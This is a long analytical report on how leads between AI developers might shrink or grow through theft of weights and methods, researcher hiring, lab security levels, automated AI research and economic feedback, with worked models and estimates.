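A stolen method gives no immediate benefit, because the recipient must first train a model with it, which takes compute, data and good engineers. But the recipient can then use the method in every later model. For this reason, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods as more valuable than any single model. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer that had obtained this technique before its publication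 could have made every model it trained much more useful. Other methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody rediscovers or replaces them.

On estimates cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a rival whose methods are eight months old would close about three months of the leader's advantage by stealing its latest methods. Better methods multiply effective compute about threefold a year, and the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Effective compute therefore grows about 15-fold a year, so having f times as much of it equals a lead of 12 × ln f/ln 15 months. The rival's older methods get about half as much from each chip as the leader's do, so the theft would double its effective compute, making f equal to 2.

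In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecasts that Western methods will give at least a tenfold advantage. By the same arithmetic, that implies a much bigger loss, ten months or more. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is more accurate because the methods are unpublished.

Practical knowledge includes which experiments failed, how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, and which ideas are worth trying next. Much of it is never written down, so rivals usually get it by hiring someone who has it. The new employer immediately gains an experienced researcher, but one person rarely knows the whole process, and he or she needs chips and colleagues to apply the knowledge. Knowledge of particular methods goes out of date as fast as the methods do, though good judgement about research lasts longer. Unlike a theft, a resignation also deprives the leader of the researcher.

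### How well do developers protect their models?

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same kinds of attackers to define five levels for algorithmic secrets. The last column of the table gives examples of what their levels would require of staff.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What protecting methods asks of staff |
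|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Little beyond ordinary password and access rules |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | No personal devices for AI research, and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Strict travel rules, and remote work only from approved places |
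| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on secret methods, and living quarters on site |

Weights are easier to protect than methods. They are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, and most employees who use a model never need to copy them. Methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and the most valuable ones aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. Experts at a workshop for the study said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and settle for level 2 for its methods.

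Strict security can also shorten the lead it protects. For illustration, if levels 4 and 5 slowed a leader's research by a tenth, the leader would lose a little over a month of its lead each year. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that the highest levels would be very costly. Those from intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofed and shielded buildings essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

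Developers say more about the security they are working towards than about what they have achieved. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection of model weights, beginning with Claude Opus 4. Level 3 here refers to Anthropic's own scale, which is different from RAND's. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that companies across the industry guard even against their own chief executives. It also names RAND's level 4, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should try hard to do at least what it wants required of everyone, and he didn't think the policy would make that happen. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic admits that it will need to improve its defences against theft "quickly and dramatically".

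No company publishes its RAND level, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article in the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which would stop criminals but not a determined state. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is more pessimistic and describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals too. Level 5 is further off, and specialists were still drafting its requirements in 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared.

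### What have thieves taken so far?

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. By early 2024, RAND had counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of one of the best models of the time. Its examples were a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024, though neither company was the leading developer at the time.

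Other intruders got less. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. According to attacksurfaceai, the group gained access to the model, which isn't the same as copying its weights. People who can only use a model lose it once the developer revokes their access.

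In late September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five American AI companies to report every known attempt to get at their model weights. He warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead with a single click, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Alper adds that few thefts of weights are known.

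A competent spy might leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet. Some thefts would still show up in the measured lags. If a Chinese developer had stolen a current American model and released it as its own, the gap on the ECI would have fallen to almost nothing. In 2026 it never fell much below four months. This is decent evidence that nobody in China has released a newly stolen frontier model, but an intelligence service could have one and keep it for its own use.

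The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he moved confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists files on Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and on the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not model weights.

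While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In a document from that November, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it" for China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, had thrown out part of the verdict because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day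 less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

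There is no sign that the theft shortened anyone's lag. Neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan is among the Chinese developers near the frontier, and a start-up without thousands of chips has little use for plans to coordinate them. In his August ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. The case is weak evidence of what a state could do with a well-planned operation, because careless thieves are more likely to end up in court.

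### When researchers change jobs

Ding could legally have taken much of the knowledge in his head to a rival. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees from joining a competitor. A researcher there can usually move to a competitor without a waiting period.

Trade-secret law still applies to people who leave, but it is much easier to enforce against copied files than against remembered ideas. It is also slow. Ding was sentenced more than four years after he took his first files in May 2022. A court can punish a theft and perhaps deter the next one, but it can't restore a lead of a few months.

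Some researchers leave companies with a lot of compute for companies with less, as when OpenAI staff went to Mistral, but Epoch AI points out that others go the other way, especially from universities to the big developers. The leaders' higher pay probably helps them attract researchers. Epoch AI suspects that higher pay is also partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

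Free movement of staff spreads knowledge among companies in California, which therefore probably makes it hard for any of them to stay far ahead of the others. But it has probably tended to favour the United States over China so far, although Epoch AI's evidence that Chinese researchers prefer to work in the United States is partly anecdotal. Strict security could change this, because levels 4 and 5 involve vetting and travel limits that many foreign researchers might fail or refuse, and those who went home would take their knowledge with them.

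Meta's 2025 recruitment drive for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is the most prominent recent attempt to reach the frontier by hiring. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered it too early to judge the result. By September, Meta's best model was still about seven months behind the leader on the ECI.

About a year of expensive recruitment didn't bring Meta level with the leaders, even though it had plenty of compute. The hiring may still have been worth the money, since Meta could have been further behind without it. The recruits knew their former employers' methods as of 2025. If methods improve threefold a year, the leaders' methods in September 2026 were more than three times as efficient as the ones the recruits knew. A company that hires its rivals' researchers learns what the rivals knew when those researchers left, and after that it has to do its own research.

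### What if a rival stole the leader's weights?

Suppose a follower is eight months behind and steals the weights of the leader's current model. The following assumptions make it possible to calculate its lag a year later:

- The leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, from the threefold and fivefold rates above.
- The follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, so the ratio between them stays the same.
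- The follower can run the stolen model on the day of the theft.
- A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute also triples the efficiency of its training by distilling the leader's public models.
- The follower steals nothing more, and neither side's AI speeds up its research.

| | Equal compute | A tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the theft | 8 months | 8 months |
| Day of the theft | none | none |
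| A year later, if the follower learns nothing about training | 8 months | 8 months |
| A year later, if it learns all the leader's methods | 0 to 3 months | about 5 months |

If the follower learns nothing about how the leader trained the stolen model, the benefit is temporary. The stolen model stays the same, while the follower's own models keep improving, eight months behind the frontier. After eight months, the follower's own best model is as good as the stolen one, and the theft no longer helps. This is true regardless of how much compute the follower has, provided that it was eight months behind at the start.

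If the follower also learns the leader's methods, how much of the gain lasts depends on compute. With equal compute, the follower can train models as good as the leader's, but it may finish them up to three months later because the leader will already have started training its next model with newer methods. If the follower has a tenth of the compute and distillation makes up a factor of three, an effective compute gap of 3.3-fold remains. That gap amounts to a lead of about five months, down permanently from eight before the theft.

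A thief who took only the weights could learn some of the methods behind the model but not all of them, so they would probably end up closer to eight months than to the figures in the last row. Taking the secrets as well would do the leader much more lasting damage.

The assumed rates have only a small effect on how far behind a follower would be. The MIRI researcher's estimate of 20-fold progress a year already includes distillation. If that estimate is right, a follower with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would be six months behind instead of five.

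A follower that steals the leader's model has no lag on the day of the theft, but it is still at a disadvantage if it has less compute. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, which matters a great deal if the model is mainly used to do the work of thousands of engineers or hackers. The follower could try to improve the model with further training, but on these assumptions its biggest possible training run a year later would use half as much compute as the leader used to train the stolen model. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, that run could use five times as much compute as the stolen model's training did.

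Khanna is therefore right that a theft can erase the lead at first, but most of the lead would return within a year if the thief had much less compute and got only the weights. If the leader needed its advantage during specific months, for example to finish safety work or to negotiate from strength, a theft at the start of that period could still ruin the plan. A thief who expects only one chance has a reason to wait for such a moment, as China's leaders do in *AI 2027*.

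The last assumption in the example is the most doubtful. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research by itself. China could then use the model to build its successors and, if it took fewer precautions than the United States, reach superintelligence first.

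## Would automated AI research widen the lead?

If AI systems did AI research, the first developer to have them would speed up before its rivals did, and its lead in capability would grow at least until they automated too. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the second project's lag with the length of the takeoff, his term for the jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, because rival projects are usually months apart. If it lasts many years, several projects will go through it at once and none is likely to dominate. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

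### How a constant lag becomes a wider gap

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, with the leader four months ahead. The leader then automates its research and moves four times as fast. Over the next four months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace, while the follower only reaches the point where the leader automated. The follower is still four months behind in time, but the capability gap has quadrupled. If the old pace was 14 ECI points a year, the gap has grown from about 5 points to about 19, nearly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

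If the follower then automates too, gets the same speed-up, and the pace holds at four times the old one, the gap stays at 16 months of old-pace progress and the lag at four months. If each developer's pace instead doubles every four months, the gap doubles as well, to 32 months and then 64, while the lag stays at four months. A ceiling on progress would close the gap. If nobody can get more than 24 months of old-pace progress past the point of automation, a leader moving at four times the old pace reaches that limit after six months, and the follower catches up four months later.

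These results assume that the follower automates its research independently and gets the same fourfold speedup. With fewer chips, it might only double its pace. Once it automated, the lag would grow by half a month every month, reaching eight months a year after the leader automated. But if the leader rented out its AI researchers from the first day, both developers would speed up fourfold. The follower would still be four months behind at the old pace, but it could now make that much progress in one month, so the lag would shrink to a month. Automation therefore widens a lead most when the leader keeps its AI researchers to itself.

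### Can one project pull ahead if progress is gradual?

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual and spread among many developers. The usual objection was that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards each of its innovations, and can use everything public plus its own hoard. Suppose the world has published 1,000 innovations, the leader is hoarding 100 more, and its nearest rival is hoarding 60. The leader can use 1,100 and the rival 1,060. The other projects' combined hoards may be far larger than the leader's, but no project can use another's hoard. If having more innovations speeds up research, the leader pulls further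 ahead.

A hoard of innovations loses its value if they leak, if spies steal them, or if the project sells products that others can copy. Kokotajlo argued that progress might become 10 to 100 times faster without a matching increase in leaks and successful spying, because people would still work in human institutions and use much the same internet. He wasn't very confident about this, since new AI tools could make spying either easier or harder.

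In an extension of Gan's simplest model, the effect of faster research on the lead depends heavily on whether diffusion speeds up too. The leader advances at a steady pace p, the follower's own research advances at pace a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. The gap settles at (p − a)/δ and the lag at (1 − a/p)/δ. If the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's and diffusion closes an eighth of the gap each month, the lag is four months. If both developers' research then becomes four times as fast while diffusion stays at human speed, the lag is still four months but the gap is four times as large. If diffusion also becomes four times as fast, the lag falls to one month and the gap is the same as before the speedup.

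Kokotajlo's assumption is more plausible for ideas than for model weights, which a thief with enough chips can use at once.

Critics of the essay thought hoarding would be too expensive. A project that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research, so one that keeps its technology secret should fall behind. Kokotajlo had anticipated this objection, noting that DeepMind had gone years without a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But if AI were making the whole economy grow very fast, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be unable to the next. Kokotajlo came to accept much of the criticism. A company could avoid the problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, and a government could pay for a secret project with taxes.

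The claim that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the Industrial Revolution was about great powers, and others objected that an AI company is tiny by comparison. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo instead had in mind a company gaining control of its own government through lobbying and activism, not by fighting it.

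Rivals might also pool their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than forming a trade bloc, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as a project, and could gain a decisive advantage too. If coalitions are counted this way, his estimate still holds but is less alarming, because a broad leading coalition would concentrate power much less than a single company would.

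The essay also contains an arithmetic slip that favours its conclusion. In Kokotajlo's story, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Half a year at 10 to 100 times that pace equals 5 to 50 years. The six-month lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

By early 2021 Kokotajlo had found a more serious mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. A project that is 100 ideas ahead has a one-year lead if its rivals find 100 ideas a year, but only a five-week lead if they find 1,000.

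He compared two projects that hoard their ideas to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much smaller.

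He later wrote, "My original argument was wrong," so the 30 percent estimate shouldn't be cited as his later view. He didn't give a new number, but he still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

His correction matters less when the leaders do most of the important research themselves and keep it secret. In 2026 frontier developers published few of their best methods, but rivals still reproduced many of those methods within months. Each developer's progress therefore probably depends partly on its own research and partly on advances that all developers share.

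### Could AI keep accelerating without more chips?

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They expected a large initial speed-up because a developer can run so many copies of a model. The chips that trained a frontier model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years. They roughly guessed that AI software would double in efficiency every month or two instead of every six months, which is three to six times the old pace. The fourfold speed-up in the example above is within that range.

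Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, those two need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress continues but slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

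If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. This is a software intelligence explosion, though physical limits would stop it at some point. If the number of papers needed doubles each time, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate, which is the dividing line between a fizzle and an explosion.

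The table adds a follower with equal hardware that starts the same process four months after the leader. It shows the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the follower's.

| Months after the leader automates | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 24 | 1 (level) | 4 | past the point where the model breaks down |

For real software, Eth and Davidson use a variable r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. An explosion requires r greater than 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last.

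Their formula also makes Bostrom's comparison more exact. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays above 1, the whole explosion takes 1/(1 − 2^(1/r − 1)) months. When r is 3, the explosion takes 2.7 months, so a follower four months behind would still be using human researchers when it ended. When r is 1.2, it takes about nine months, and the same follower would have been automating research for the last five.

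There is little historical evidence on the value of r. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one class of logic problem. Eth and Davidson adjusted these estimates upward, to roughly 1 to 4, because the data leave out some ways of improving a finished model and measure only efficiency, not new abilities.

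That history comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have to find better methods without running more or larger experiments, except where better software reduced the computing power each experiment needed. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. There would be no explosion at the bottom of that range, while an explosion at the top would last about three and a half months, which is shorter than the measured lag of most of the leaders' rivals in 2026. The range is too wide to show whether a leader would pull far ahead.

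Training time could also slow an explosion. If the first new model takes two months to train and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the limit would be 20 months. In either case, a follower four months behind would have time to begin its own takeoff. Eth and Davidson think this bottleneck would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, and developers in a hurry could choose shorter training runs. A delay still matters for the size of the lead, because Bostrom's comparison depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

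### How much research had AI taken over by 2026?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

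In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with most of the rest, so the speed-up could be larger, but we can't calculate it from the index. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

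The steps that AI doesn't automate may limit how much research speeds up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If AI automated 95 percent of research tasks, people would still have to do the other 5 percent. If they spent all their time on those tasks, they could do them 20 times as fast as before, so research as a whole could speed up at most 20 times.

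So far the pace of progress has changed less than the share of work that is automated. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The ECI doesn't show one either, since the best public score kept rising by about 14 points a year. A speedup inside a company might take some months to appear in the public scores.

Such a change is hard to detect from public evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

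Economists have nevertheless tried to measure the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more compute. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which makes it 1.
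- The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. They leave this unknown at first.
- The number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Their estimate is 6.5.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra ECI point must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive (1/6.5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from what engineers report about their own work, that the gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives about 0.6, and the product would have to exceed 1. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", although it seems to be getting stronger.

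This conclusion could easily change with better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the product to about 1.2, past the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the product. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

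The 9 percent figure is no more reliable, because it relies on people's impressions of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's estimate of the gain from Claude Mythos Preview was roughly fourfold. The upward trend is clear, but neither the survey nor Anthropic's estimate measures how many more discoveries the researchers made.

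Eth and Davidson's higher estimates apply to a later stage, when AI does all the research and each doubling in software effectively doubles the research workforce. So the feedback could be too weak in 2026 but strong enough after full automation.

A lead can widen well before then. If each developer uses only its own model, then at 9 percent per point, one whose model is 5 ECI points better than its rival's gets about one and a half times as much research productivity from AI. That gives Anthropic and OpenAI a real advantage over the companies about 5 points behind them, but neither gains much over the other, since their best public models were level in September 2026 and both companies were automating their research.

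### What would a shortage of compute do?

Automated researchers would still need chips for experiments, which took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If good ideas can't replace experiments, a million automated researchers would mostly wait for results. The leader's pace would then depend on its supply of chips, and its lead would grow much more slowly than in an intelligence explosion.

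Eth and Davidson suggest several ways that automated AI researchers could get round a shortage of compute for experiments. The researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and work on methods that need little compute. They could also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, some methods only work at large scale, so small experiments would miss them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

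Bottlenecks could also make progress come in spurts. AI may be very good at improving some parts of training, such as code whose speed is easy to test automatically, and much worse at designing new kinds of model. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. The leader would pull ahead during the spurt and then stall, and the follower could catch up by making the same improvements later. The leader could also get far ahead at optimising algorithms without its AI becoming much better at the work that brings economic or military power.

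A shortage of compute would be worse for a follower that already has fewer chips than the leader. While people do the research, the follower can partly compensate by hiring as many good researchers as the leader. Once AI does the research, both the researchers and the experiments run on chips. Suppose, for example, that research effort is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the compute for experiments. Before automation, a leader with equal staff and ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the follower's research effort. After automation, it also has ten times as many AI researchers, so its research effort is ten times the follower's.

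## Can a head start become lasting economic dominance?

A country with better AI can produce more, spend some of the extra income on data centres and research, and get further ahead, but its rivals can copy its methods and catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models this contest. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't mean that the leader can coerce anyone, and it can arise without a dramatic jump in what AI can do.

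### A model of a leader and a follower

In the model, two groups of countries each produce a single good using capital, people and AI workers. Sytsma assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can do. He tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- T, technology: how productive each worker is, human or AI
- D, deployment: how much AI adds to the workforce
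- H, hardware: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- Y, income per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. With time measured in years, the first three gaps change as follows:

- dT/dt = s₁ + f·T + β·min(D, H)
- dD/dt = s₂ + ρ·T − g·D − τ·max(D − H, 0)
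- dH/dt = s₃ + μ·Y − k·H

The three s terms represent the head start, an outside advantage for the leader that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The rates at which the follower catches up in deployment and hardware are g and k. A negative f likewise sets how fast the follower catches up in technology, but a positive f makes a technology gap self-reinforcing. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI at scale, ρ measures how much improved technology speeds up deployment, and μ measures how much of any extra income goes into hardware. The τ term slows deployment when it exceeds what the hardware can support.

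If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap, Y, equals the productivity gap, T + D. If investment responds slowly, Y is 0.3K + 0.7(T + D), where K is the gap in capital per person. In that case, 70 percent of a new productivity gap shows up in income at once, and the rest follows over many years as the leader builds up capital.

### Three ways for the gap to grow

Once the head start fades, the other numbers determine whether the gaps shrink or grow. The simplest way for the gaps to grow is self-improving technology. If f is positive, better AI helps the leader develop still better AI faster than the follower can copy it, as in the software intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson studied.

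The leader can also pull away by learning from deployment. Widely used AI produces data and experience that improve it, and the improvements lead to wider use. Even if the follower would close the technology and deployment gaps without this feedback, the gaps grow if the product of the strengths of the two feedback effects (β × ρ) is greater than the product of the rates at which the follower closes the two gaps (|f| × g). For example, if the follower closes both gaps at a rate of 0.2 a year, the gaps grow when β and ρ are each just over 0.2.

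When hardware is scarce, the leader needs more chips to deploy more AI, and it can spend its extra income on them. This reinvestment widens the gaps if β × μ is greater than |f| × (k − μ).

In one of Sytsma's examples, the follower closes each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, but learning is very strong, with β and ρ both at 0.9 and μ at 0.1. By the formulas above, the gaps eventually double about once a year if hardware is plentiful and grow by about 17 percent a year if it is short. The shortage greatly slows the leader, but the follower still falls further behind because the leader is richer and can buy more of whatever is scarce.

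### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and investment speed. He counted the runs that reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With a gap that large, a leader putting a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year.

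| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
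| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

In this model, a longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes the share of runs in which the gap closes.

That result follows from the form of the equations. In a nearly linear model like this one, the coefficients determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and a head start mainly changes its starting size. In reality, a long head start might change the coefficients too. A leader could use the time to buy up the supply of chips, which would make catching up harder. Or followers might copy more eagerly as the gap widened, and Sytsma notes that the gap would then level off at a large but finite size. The simulations can't show which is more likely.

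A 24-month head start in the model means that the leader has an extra advantage for 24 months, not that it is 24 months ahead. The resulting gap depends on how strong that advantage is. For example, if the leader's technology gains on the follower's at a rate of 0.5 a year for six months, it ends up about 28 percent better. The table is therefore not a forecast for a developer that is six months or two years ahead on the ECI.

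Many of the growing gaps are small. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed under 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included self-improving technology. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the others, and learning from deployment for two. Learning alone rarely accounts for the gap because a leader that deploys AI quickly usually runs short of hardware, and its progress then depends on reinvestment. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

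### How much do the assumptions decide?

About half of the runs reached a 100-fold gap. That share depends on the ranges from which Sytsma sampled the assumptions, so it isn't the probability of such a gap.

The range for f matters most. He drew f uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of the runs. A positive f makes the gap grow whatever the other sampled values are, so his choice of range guaranteed that those runs would diverge. A little over half of the remaining runs converged.

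About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive f, and 1,942 of these, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, only 82 did, or about 5 percent. Someone who accepts all the other ranges but thinks AI technology has a 20 percent chance of being self-improving in this sense should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20 percent.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's figure that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If automation made this growth four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others copy its advances. Multiplying 4.2 by these two fractions gives about 0.5.

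However, this calculation gives an amount to add to the technology gap each year, while the model uses it as the gap's growth rate. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's, adding 0.5 to the gap each year makes it 16 times as good after a little over four years, but using 0.5 as a growth rate makes it 256 times as good. The gap might grow at such a rate if technology kept speeding up its own development, but not after a one-time fourfold speed-up. The strongest self-improvement in the simulations therefore seems to go well beyond what the calculation supports.

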